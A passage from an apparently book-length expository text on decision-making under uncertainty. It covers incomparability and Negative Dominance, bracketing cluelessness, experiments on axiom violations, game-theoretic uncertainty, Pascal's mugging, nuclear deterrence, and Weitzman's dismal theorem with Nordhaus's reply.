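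Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, find a conflict that does not depend on comparing results coin side by coin side. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist earns slightly more. A coin toss will settle the careers of two people, here called Pat and Sam:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pat is an artist, Sam a banker | Pat is a banker, Sam an artist |
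| 2 | Both are artists, and Pat earns slightly more | Both are bankers |

Each person has an even chance of each career under both lotteries, but Pat would be a better-paid artist under Lottery 2. Lottery 2 is therefore better for Pat and just as good for Sam, which suggests that it is better overall. Yet neither of its possible outcomes is better than either outcome of Lottery 1, because in every comparison somebody swaps one career for an incomparable one. Tarsney and colleagues use the name Negative Dominance for the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Anyone who believes that some lives are incomparable must reject either Negative Dominance or the principle that a lottery is better overall if it gives some people better prospects and no one else worse ones. The result extends to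 incomparable populations, so it also applies to impartial altruists.

Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) supports Negative Dominance, which looks harmless, with the example of a shopper who is offered a gamble on two goods. One outcome adds four units of the first good and removes two of the second, and the other removes two of the first and adds four of the second. If the outcomes are equally likely, the shopper gains one unit of each good on average. But the shopper will get only one of the outcomes, and may prefer neither to what they already have.

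Francis and Gustafsson draw the opposite conclusion from a similar case. A job offers 160,000 dollars a year and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of 100,000 dollars with 55 days or 200,000 dollars with five. The gamble averages 150,000 dollars and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amount should prefer the certain package. They may do so without preferring it to either package the gamble could give, which violates Negative Dominance.

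Tarsney and colleagues think that believers in incomparability should probably give up Negative Dominance, and they suggest a replacement based on every acceptable way of ranking the incomparable outcomes. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, Lottery 2's result on heads is better than either result of Lottery 1. If the banker's life is better, Lottery 2's result on tails is better than either. So Lottery 2 has a result better than both of Lottery 1's on any acceptable ranking, although there may be no fact about which result it is.

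This suits imprecise probabilities well, since each probability function in the set already gives a complete ranking. Someone who uses maximality can follow stochastic dominance, reject deference and still leave some options unranked. But they can then no longer defend a lack of preference by pointing out that they would still lack one if they knew everything. DiGiovanni adds that the argument does not show which of two charities has better consequences, or why. At most, it shows that an impartial altruist should have some ranking.

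### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues accept cluelessness but try to recover the common-sense verdict on bed nets. Under their proposal, called bracketing, an agent sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides on the basis of the rest. In Mogensen's example, the donor is clueless only about the effects on future people. Without those effects, the nets are worth 10 and the wishes 1, so bracketing favours the nets.

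The simplest version looks at each beneficiary separately and ignores anyone for whom the functions disagree about which option is better. This can recommend an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose the probability of E could be anything from 0 to 1:

| Option | Ann, either way | Bob, if E | Cat, if E | Bob, if not E | Cat, if not E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
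| B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Option A is better for Ann, but it is unclear which option is better for Bob or Cat. Under the simple version, we therefore ignore Bob and Cat and choose A. But B produces 20 units of good whether or not E happens, and A produces only 11.

Kollin and colleagues prefer a version that uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom one option is better, or both are equally good, on every function. Here that group is all three people, so the rule selects B. When all the functions agree, the rule gives the same result as ordinary consequentialism. When the largest groups favour different options, it gives no answer.

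This version still leads to cycles. Again, E could have any probability:

| Option | Ann, either way | Bob, if E | Bob, if not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When the agent compares A with B, or B with C, the effect on Bob is unclear, so the agent considers only Ann's interests and prefers A to B and B to C. But whatever happens, Bob gains more from C over A than Ann loses, so the agent considers both people's interests and prefers C to A.

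An agent with these preferences could be money-pumped into paying a fee to keep A. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by first removing any plan that ordinary consequentialism would reject at some stage, then applying bracketing to the remaining plans. C is better than A on every function, with or without the fee, so plans that keep A are removed. The agent then chooses B over C and pays nothing, even though bracketing alone would rank A with the fee above B. This protects the agent from needless losses, but it means the ranking of two options no longer determines the choice between them.

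Kollin and colleagues suspect that their rule may also undervalue research. A study might end the agent's cluelessness about whether an intervention helps future people. But the rule sets those people aside until it is clear what is in their interests, so it may not recommend the study even when the study seems plainly worth doing.

Proponents of bracketing expect it to favour charities with near-term benefits. A reader of the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* objected that many people who worry about AI think it could soon kill the people the bed nets protect, so an agent cannot simply set that danger aside. In the fund's case, about eight billion people are alive now, and a shift of 10⁻⁹ would save eight of them in expectation, far fewer than the safe bet would. On the hopeful estimate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, and with no chance of backfiring, the long shot would save about 2,800 and would win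 even if we count only people alive now.

The result also depends on how the agent divides up the beneficiaries. Kollin and colleagues allow them to be people, shorter episodes within lives, or regions of space and time. They lean towards regions for the far future, because the agent's choice affects who will exist. If the fund treats each century as a separate region, it can set aside the later ones and save a thousand people in this one. If it treats each country over its whole future as a single region, the unclear future effects fall into the same regions as the lives saved. The fund may then be clueless about every region, in which case bracketing provides no guidance. A defender of bracketing can insist on the finest possible division, but for the distant future that requires identifying beneficiaries about whom the fund knows almost nothing.

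## Experiments and surveys on how people choose

Critics of expected-utility maximisation often rely on preferences they expect readers to share, such as taking Allais's sure million, betting on red in Ellsberg's urn or refusing to pay Pascal's mugger. Such preferences cannot refute a norm by themselves, and they are weak evidence against an axiom if few people have them, or if most people give them up once they see the conflict with the axiom.

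In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed testing whether people's choices are rational by explaining which axiom the choices break and seeing whether people want to change them. However, people may stick to their choices because they did not understand the explanation. Gilboa would still call those choices rational, but in a weaker sense than a critic of the axioms needs.

### Arguing with people about their choices

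*Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (MacCrimmon, 1968) reports an early test. MacCrimmon gave business executives problems that tempt people to break the axioms, then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. In early experiments like this one, people often wanted to correct intransitive choices, but they may have been agreeing with an expert out of politeness.

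In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. They gave 29 people a hypothetical version of Allais's choices. Those who broke the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read an argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, the most common response was still to break the principle.

More recently, 147 people in Germany went through the same procedure for real money. The share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after they read an argument, but many individuals changed sides. Of the 60 who read the case for the principle, 32 switched to obeying it, and of the 87 who read the case against it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern. An experimenter who presented only one of the arguments could have reported that reflection favours Savage or that it favours Allais, depending on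 which argument it was.

### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which decision rules they wanted to follow, then tested whether they followed them. Participants saw a picture of each rule, with coloured circles standing for lotteries, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. On average, about 85% accepted each of six standard rules. Only about 10% accepted the opposite rules, such as one that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C.

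Participants then chose among lotteries that the experimenters had selected to provoke violations. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had accepted, a screen showed them the conflict. They could change the choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
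| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(The rule about irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A when only A and B are on offer. A few participants made other changes, so the rows do not all add up to 100%.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by the chooser's own standards. The overall figures support this, but the evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom that critics most often reject, than for transitivity. In nearly half of the conflicts over independence, people continued to accept the rule and break it. Tiredness may explain some of these cases, since people seemed to leave more conflicts unresolved towards the end of the session.

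A larger online experiment by the same researchers, with 500 participants, casts more doubt on the case for independence. When participants had accepted independence but made choices that broke it, they changed those choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases. The rate was the same when they had accepted the opposite of independence and broken that. Nobody defends the opposite rule, so some participants were probably just deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

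Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data, allowing for the fact that one person could contribute many conflicts. People were reliably more willing to adjust their choices to the standard rule than to its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The researchers then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the standard rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite, so they left most violations uncorrected even for one of the two most successful axioms.

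Bayle and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people break the independence axiom. People may understand the axiom and reject it, which would support Allais, or they may find it too complicated to see why their choices break it, which would support neither side. The experiments with written arguments give some support to the first explanation, because many participants still broke the axiom after it was explained using two choices they had just made.

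### Deliberate violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms, because sensible rules look more attractive beside their absurd opposites and an abstract picture gives people no reason to make an exception. Their own experiment left out the opposite rules, displayed lotteries so that possible regrets were visible, and let all 237 participants revise all their choices. Acceptance of the axioms ranged from 83% for stochastic dominance to 40% for the part of independence that Allais's choices break.

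Each participant faced four rules, which gave 948 cases. People obeyed the rule throughout in 59% of cases, and another 16% were hard to interpret. In the remaining quarter, people had clearly broken the rule, either by mistake or on purpose. About 30% of these were mistakes, and the person eventually accepted the rule and corrected the choices. In the other 70%, the person declined the rule and kept the choices that broke it.

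One of the problems tested stochastic dominance, with prizes in euros:

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying 30 euros, but Lottery 1 has a 62% chance of paying at least 9 euros and Lottery 2 only a 58% chance. Lottery 1 therefore dominates. Someone might still choose Lottery 2 to avoid the regret of getting nothing from Lottery 1 when Lottery 2 would have paid 30 euros. Just over half of the participants chose the dominated lottery at least once in two problems of this kind, and deliberate violations were about as common as mistakes.

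This is a problem for anyone who thinks a preference is reasonable because people stand by it. By that standard, it is reasonable to violate stochastic dominance, a rule that nearly everyone in the dispute over expected utility accepts. A defender of dominance can redescribe the outcomes to include regret, but a defender of independence can do the same. It is also unclear how many participants rejected the rules themselves. The experimenters presented each rule as a "choice assistant", and people may decline an assistant simply because they like to decide for themselves.

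The results also depend on how people learn of the conflict. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, describing essentially the same decision in different ways. They pointed out inconsistencies in the answers without stating any axiom, and let the students reconsider. On average, the new answers fitted almost all the axioms better. People usually want a single answer once they notice that they have answered one question in two ways. But Allais's choices look like two different questions, and someone who treats them as one has already accepted much of Savage's case.

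Random slips do not fully explain Allais's pattern either. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues developed a way to separate noise from preference without assuming any particular theory of choice, and found a systematic preference for choices of Allais's kind. That preference could still be a systematic mistake.

### Attitudes to unknown odds

Ellsberg's urn raises similar questions about ambiguity, where the chooser does not know the odds. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti tested policymakers at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris, who generally preferred known odds to unknown ones. Berger and Bosetti concluded that this preference need not be irrational.

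Some experiments test whether people who avoid unknown odds also make mistakes with known ones. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an urn contains only red balls or only black ones, and someone then draws a ball. The chance of red is one half, as it is with an urn that holds five balls of each colour. In 2007 the economist Yoram Halevy found that people who valued bets on the two urns equally were nearly always indifferent to unknown odds as well, while those who disliked unknown odds usually valued the two bets differently. This suggests that the dislike comes from trouble with multi-stage probabilities. But Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido found a much weaker link in 2015, so confusion is probably only part of the explanation.

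Many people also do not share this dislike. In a representative survey of American households that Stephen Dimmock and colleagues published in 2016, 52% preferred known odds and 38% preferred unknown ones. Only 10% were indifferent, the response Savage's theory predicts for someone who sees no reason to favour one colour over another.

Attitudes to unknown odds often reverse when the chance of winning is small. If an urn contains balls of ten colours in an unknown mixture, many people would rather bet on one colour than take a known 10% chance of the same prize. This is a problem for anyone who cites Ellsberg's choices in support of maximin, which favours the known 10% because the urn might contain no balls of the chosen colour. The charitable fund's long shot is also an unlikely gain with unknown odds, so a survey might find that uncertainty about the odds made it more popular.

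### Long odds and large numbers

People sometimes prefer a long shot to a certain gain of the same expected value. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a hypothetical choice between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a one-in-1,000 chance of 5,000, and 72% took the long shot. When the amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain. The same people may therefore buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

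Whether people prefer a sure rescue to a gamble can depend on the wording. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In the group that read this version, 72% chose the sure rescue. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the gamble. Only the description had changed, so neither majority is good evidence about how much certainty is worth when lives are at stake.

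People struggle even to tell much smaller probabilities apart. In 2001 Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to judge the danger from a chemical plant. The answers hardly differed whether the chance of death was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. People distinguished these risks only after reading detailed comparisons with more familiar ones. The fund's 10⁻⁹ is a hundred times smaller than the smallest of these probabilities, and the philosophers' one in a googol is far smaller still.

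People also disagree about which probabilities are too small to matter. In a 1993 laboratory experiment by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, participants bid real money for insurance against a 1% chance of a loss. Some offered almost nothing, while others offered far more than the expected loss. Asking what ordinary people disregard will therefore not produce a single threshold for ignoring small probabilities, because people differ even about a 1% chance.

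People have similar trouble with large numbers. In a well-known survey from the early 1990s, respondents said they would pay an average of 80 dollars to prevent 2,000 migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds, 78 dollars for 20,000 birds and 88 dollars for 200,000. Critics pointed out that the survey described even the largest number as only about 2% of the population, so respondents may have considered all three losses small. But people can also judge the saving of human lives by proportion. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a grant of 10 million dollars. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. By those answers, saving 50,000 people would justify the grant only if the disease threatened a small enough group.

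People say they would pay barely more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000, more likely because the picture that comes to mind, perhaps a single bird covered in oil, is the same whatever the number. A utility function with a ceiling could also explain these answers, but it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence for a ceiling on the value of birds or lives. Someone who saw the three versions of the question side by side would probably want to pay more for the larger rescue.

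This unreliability weakens both the intuition that a one-in-a-googol chance of a wonderful future is worthless and the opposite intuition that 10¹⁷ future lives are too important to ignore. It casts less doubt on the choices people make in Allais's problem, where the numbers are small enough to check ticket by ticket. Many people stand by those choices after reading the case against them. They may still give too little weight to the difference between a 10% and an 11% chance, but the appeal of a sure million doesn't depend on a number nobody can imagine. Popular reactions are therefore better evidence that some risk aversion is reasonable than that the fund should turn down its long shot.

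## Game-theoretic models: uncertainty about other agents

It is harder to assign probabilities to the choices of governments, donors and rivals than to a coin toss, because they may act differently once they learn what someone else plans to do. Game theory began with a kind of conflict in which nobody needs such probabilities.

### Matching pennies

Ruth and Carl each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal it. The table shows how many dollars Carl pays Ruth, with a minus sign where Ruth pays Carl:

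| | Carl: heads | Carl: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: heads | 3 | −1 |
| Ruth: tails | −1 | 1 |

Suppose Ruth plays heads with probability p. On average she wins 4p − 1 dollars if Carl plays heads and 1 − 2p if he plays tails. These are equal when p is 1/3, so if Ruth plays heads a third of the time, she averages 33 cents whatever Carl does. Any other mix does worse against one of Carl's choices. Carl can hold her average to 33 cents by also playing heads a third of the time. In 1928 von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which says that every finite two-player game of pure conflict has a value like this, an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding.

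Ruth uses expected value here only to average over her own randomising device, whose odds she knows. If she had good reason to think Carl played heads half the time, she could play heads every time and win a dollar on average. The case for the safe mix is that a clever opponent would exploit any predictable departure from it.

That case depends on Carl gaining whatever Ruth loses. *Game Theory (Part 15)* explains that expecting the worst from an opponent makes sense in such a game but fails in most others. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet but forgotten where. Each gets 10 if both go to the station, 1 if both go to the café, and nothing if they miss each other. A friend who maximises the guaranteed minimum goes to the café ten times out of eleven, which secures an average of 0.91. If both friends do this, each averages only 0.91.

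### Nash, Harsanyi and the return of expected utility

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy has the highest expected utility against the others' actual strategies. Sass (2013), in *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*, analyses a version of matching pennies in which Ruth's payoffs stay the same, but Carl loses a dollar when the coins match and wins one when they don't. In equilibrium Ruth now plays heads half the time, because only that mix gives Carl no reason to favour either side. She still averages 33 cents, but this is no longer guaranteed, since she would average nothing if Carl always played tails. Her strategy is a best reply only if she is right about how Carl plays.

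Players may also be unsure what the others want. Ruth's choice then depends on what she thinks Carl's payoffs are, what she thinks he believes about hers, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced this series with an imaginary lottery. In one example, two competing firms do not know each other's costs. The lottery first draws a "type" for each firm, which fixes its costs, its finances and what it knows about its rival. Each firm sees only its own type, but both know the lottery's probabilities, called the common prior. Each firm can therefore calculate how likely each of its rival's types is and choose the prices and output with the highest expected profit.

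### Where the assumptions give way

Savage's theory does not require a common prior. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) quotes Savage as accepting that two reasonable people may draw different degrees of confidence from the same evidence. With a common prior, all disagreement comes from differences in information. As a result, according to *Data as Commodity* (2025), people cannot "agree to disagree", and purely speculative trade is impossible because a willing counterparty is a sign that the bet is bad. This description does not fit the participants in the tournament on existential risk, whose estimates barely moved after months of argument.

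Players in a game can still maximise expected utility without a common prior. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, prove that a wide class of these games has equilibria. Their condition on beliefs always holds when each player has finitely many possible types. But predicting the outcome then requires knowing what each player believes, because the beliefs can't all be derived from one shared prior.

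A game may also have several equilibria. The two friends are in equilibrium if both go to the station or both go to the café. Each should choose the station if the other has more than a one-in-eleven chance of going there, but that chance depends on what the other expects, and the theory does not determine it. Countries deciding whether to join a costly safety agreement face the same problem if the agreement works only when most of them join.

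Players unaware of some moves cause deeper trouble. Harsanyi treats a move that a player cannot make as one that would always give that player a terrible payoff. This works only if the other players can think of the move. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, drop that requirement. In their example, with Ruth and Carl as the players, Ruth can stop the game or hand the choice to Carl:

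| Course of play | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth stops | 1 | 1 |
| Ruth continues, Carl goes down | 2 | 3 |
| Ruth continues, Carl goes across | 0 | 2 |

Carl prefers going down, so Ruth should continue. If she has never thought of Carl going down, she expects to get nothing from continuing, so she stops. Now suppose she knows about that move but thinks there is a probability p that Carl does not. Continuing is worth 2(1 − p) to her and stopping is worth 1, so she stops if p is above one half. Both players can therefore end up with 1 each even when both know every move. In another equilibrium, Ruth stops whatever p is, because she expects Carl to go across even if he knows he could go down. Carl loses nothing by planning this, since he never gets to move.

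Ruth might also suspect that Carl has a move she cannot name. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual" move and let her guess its payoffs, much as a chess program looks a few moves ahead and then scores the position. If she thinks Carl is 60% likely to make the unknown move, she should continue when she expects a payoff from it of more than about 1.67. She is still maximising expected utility, but with a guess in place of the missing outcome. The full model also requires a modeller who knows every move, and nobody has that knowledge about the far future.

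### Equilibrium with sets of probabilities

Some theorists let players use sets of probabilities, which can change a game's outcome completely. Sass takes an example from the economist Joseph Greenberg, in which countries A and B each choose peace or war. If war breaks out, a superpower cannot tell who started it, but punishes one of them anyway. The payoffs are for A, B and the superpower, in that order:

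| | Superpower punishes A | Superpower punishes B |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to war | 0, 9, 1 | 9, 0, 0 |
| Only B goes to war | 3, 9, 0 | 6, 0, 1 |
| Both choose peace | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

Let P be the probability that the superpower would punish A. If B chooses peace, war is worth 9(1 − P) to A, so A also chooses peace only if P is at least 5/9. B chooses peace only if P is at most 4/9. No single value of P deters both countries, and war is certain in the only Nash equilibrium.

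Now suppose the superpower bases its decision on a draw from an urn like Ellsberg's, so all anyone knows is that P lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If both countries follow maximin expected utility, A evaluates war as if P were 0.6 and B as if it were 0.4. War is then worth 3.6 to each of them, so both choose peace, and the superpower is willing to keep using the urn.

Sass compares this with the talks between Egypt and Israel after the 1973 war, in which, by Henry Kissinger's account, each side feared punishment if the talks failed. But the example of A and B can be explained without sets of probabilities. If A were convinced that P was 0.6 and B that it was 0.4, both would maximise ordinary expected utility by choosing peace, and since no war would follow, neither would discover a mistake. This explanation fits the historical case just as well.

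Other theorists look for strategies that do reasonably well whatever the probabilities are. In Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's *Compromise, Don't Optimize* (2020), players seek a compromise that performs well under every probability function they still consider possible. Sass studies strategies that secure a fixed average payoff. In the second version of matching pennies, suppose Ruth knows only that Carl plays heads between a quarter and half of the time. Her equilibrium mix then guarantees an average of 25 cents, whereas playing heads a third of the time still guarantees 33. But this safer mix can't be used to predict how either player will act, because if Carl expected it, he would always play heads, and Ruth could then win three dollars a game by doing the same.

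### A mugger who moves second

Pascal's mugger names the reward after hearing Pascal's probability. Hiller and Hasan have Pascal compare this to a contest to say the higher number, in which "the person who goes second can always win". Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day, and Pascal assigns probability p(R) to a promise of R happy days being kept. If he hands over the wallet whenever R × p(R) is greater than 1, a mugger who knows this rule needs only one promise that meets this condition. Such a promise exists unless p(R) is at most 1/R for every R.

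A known policy of paying also attracts more muggers. A reader of *Pascal’s Mugging* objected that anyone could manipulate such an agent with unfounded claims about big numbers, and that word would get around. Suppose Pascal has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of ever meeting an honest mugger, whatever his reputation, and that every mugger promises 10¹⁸ days. Paying everyone then has an expected gain of 100 days, however many impostors turn up:

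| Demands over Pascal's life | Cost in days | Expected gain in days | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | +99 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | −9,900 |

With 10,000 demands, the chance that any particular mugger is honest falls to 10⁻²⁰. Pascal then has a good reason to refuse without ignoring small probabilities, unless the promise is large enough. Even if he received one demand a second for 80 years, a promise of more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ days would be worth the wallet.

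Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, while Bostrom's offers a trade. According to the post *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, an agent can deal with the threat by committing in advance to ignore blackmail, but this commitment does not help against the trade. Even against threats, it works only on muggers who would not bother to threaten someone who never pays. At Yudkowsky's stakes, the slightest chance of meeting a mugger who would make the threat anyway would determine the agent's decision.

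Under these replies, the agent still maximises expected utility, but compares policies instead of single acts and includes each policy's effect on what other people do. If future muggers will hear about today's payment, even an agent who considers one act at a time will take that into account. The two approaches differ when a demand is secret or the last the agent will face. Paying may then have the higher expected utility as a single act, even though the agent would have done better with a firm policy of refusing. Keeping to that policy requires resolute choice. Thinking about policies therefore helps against exploitation, but it does not solve fanaticism in general, because some threats, such as an asteroid strike, do not become more likely when people are known to prepare for them.

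The charitable fund faces a milder form of exploitation. Its long shot breaks even at a shift of 10⁻¹⁴, so applicants who know this have an incentive to claim a larger shift, and nobody can check the claim. Trustees could require independent estimates or limit spending on claims they cannot test. Either policy might well have the highest expected utility.

### Nuclear deterrence

Deterrence relies on governments taking small chances of disaster seriously. If the harm from nuclear retaliation would be a million times as great as the gain from attacking, any chance of retaliation above one in a million should deter an attacker who maximises expected value. A government that ignored all chances below one in 10,000 might attack anyway if the chance of retaliation was below that threshold. It might also stumble into war through a series of minor provocations, each carrying a risk it ignored, like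 a person who keeps pressing a button that pays a dollar and carries a tiny risk of death.

Governments often leave their enemies guessing. Saddam Hussein told close advisers that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt about it, for fear of inviting attack. In Greenberg's game such vagueness keeps the peace. In a crisis where each side fears that the other will strike first, it can do the opposite. Here are one side's payoffs:

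| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Strike | −20 | −60 |

If this side puts the chance of being attacked at 20%, waiting is worth −20 and striking −28, so it waits. If it thinks the chance could be anything from 5% to 40% and judges by the worst case, waiting is worth −40 and striking −36, so it strikes. The other side can reason in the same way, and once each side realises this, it has more to fear. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) analyses a similar spiral in games where people want to act only if enough others do. Even if doubts about the situation itself would settle the choice of only a tiny portion of the players, everyone's doubts about one another can greatly enlarge the effect.

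Theory thus predicts that ambiguity can help or harm players, depending on the game. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) reports a result by the economists Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey. Greater ambiguity tends to leave everyone better off when more action by one player makes the others want to do less, and worse off when it makes them want to do more, as in an arms race. Later experiments also found that ambiguity had opposite effects in the two kinds of game.

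Mahnken and Evans (2019) argue in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Limited Great Power Conflict* that neither Russia nor China wants a nuclear exchange with the United States, but that both use ambiguity in their nuclear policies in ways that may make limited nuclear use more likely. This would be hard to test against Greenberg's more hopeful model, because both are compatible with decades without nuclear use.

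### Incentives and predictions

For decisions about the far future, game theory is most useful as a guide to incentives. Suppose other donors would cut their spending on preventing extinction by 80 cents for every dollar the fund gave. The fund's shift would fall from 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still worth 20 million lives in expectation. A reaction would matter far more if it reversed the sign of the shift, as might happen if money for missile defence led a rival to build more missiles. The trustees can use a model to identify such a reaction and what it depends on, even if they can't use it to estimate how likely the reaction is.

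Predicting what will happen also requires knowing the players' payoffs and beliefs, the moves open to them, and which equilibrium they will reach. Firms that compete every week may reveal much of this through their behaviour. Nobody knows it about the governments of the next century, let alone the next billion years. Distant generations also cannot reward or punish the fund for what it does today, so neither side can bargain with the other or deter it. For most of the long shot's value, the fund is therefore like someone betting on a coin with unknown odds, and it cannot use the minimax theorem to avoid estimating them.

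## Cases from climate economics and long-term planning

Governments that tax carbon or allocate river water also have to act before anyone can justify a probability for every outcome. Most climate economists still use expected utility but disagree about its inputs, while many water planners look for a strategy that works tolerably well under a wide range of conditions.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

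Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He compared consumption today with consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting the damage from warming.

1. Set today's consumption at 1 and call future consumption C. Utility is C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value for η, which makes utility −1/C. Utility then falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.
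2. Suppose that growth, measured as ln C, follows a bell curve whose mean and spread are known. Near-zero consumption is then so improbable that expected utility is finite.
3. In reality nobody knows the spread, which depends partly on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Economists must infer it from a limited number of studies, starting from a prior that gives some probability to every spread, however large.
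4. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a distribution with fat tails. The probability that ln C falls to −x now shrinks only as a power of x. More studies make the tail thinner, but never as thin as a bell curve's.
5. When ln C is −x, utility is −eˣ. The loss grows exponentially while its probability shrinks much more slowly, so the expected loss is infinite.

Weitzman states the result in terms of marginal utility. On these assumptions, one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption is worth an unlimited amount of consumption today.

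To illustrate how fat the tail might be, Weitzman took rough figures from 22 studies of how the climate responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide and allowed for gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He calls these numbers "unbelievably crude" and regards the crudeness as part of the problem.

The infinite loss comes from outcomes such as consumption at a trillionth of today's level, by which point everyone would have died. Weitzman therefore puts a floor under consumption, at which civilisation ends, and derives it from the value that society places on its own survival. The table assumes that η is 2 and that society can pay to remove a 0.5% risk of reaching the floor:

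| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure, and the other two payments follow from the same formula. A multiple of 100 is a rough estimate for one person's life, and nobody has a good estimate for a civilisation's. The floor makes the loss finite, but the right policy then depends on where the floor is, just as the charitable fund's choice depends on how high the ceiling on utility is.

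Weitzman concludes that governments should be more cautious about emissions, without saying how much more, and that economists who cut off the tail should have to justify doing so. Weitzman (2011) later stressed that these ideas mattered more to him than the theorem's form.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) identifies two: utility must fall without limit as consumption nears zero, and the tail of the probability distribution must be fat enough.

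The first condition has an implausible consequence. Suppose an asteroid might reduce consumption to zero, and deflecting it would cost 10 trillion dollars. A society with Weitzman's original utility function would pay this even if the probability of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). This is fanaticism about losses. Nordhaus points out that real societies tolerate tiny risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove.

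For the second condition, Nordhaus uses a simpler distribution, in which the probability that consumption falls below a small fraction c of its normal level is proportional to cᵃ. Expected utility is finite if η is less than a + 1. To estimate a, Nordhaus looked at ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of these periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. Estimates of a from this and other data ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. When a is 3, the expected loss is infinite only if η is at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

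This evidence is weaker than it looks because the worst falls in the data are Liberia's, and Liberia could still trade with and get aid from the rest of the world, which was not collapsing. Nordhaus's distribution also has a much thinner tail than Weitzman's. When a is 3, each further tenfold fall in consumption is a thousand times less likely than the one before, whereas in Weitzman's distribution it is only slightly less likely once consumption is low enough.

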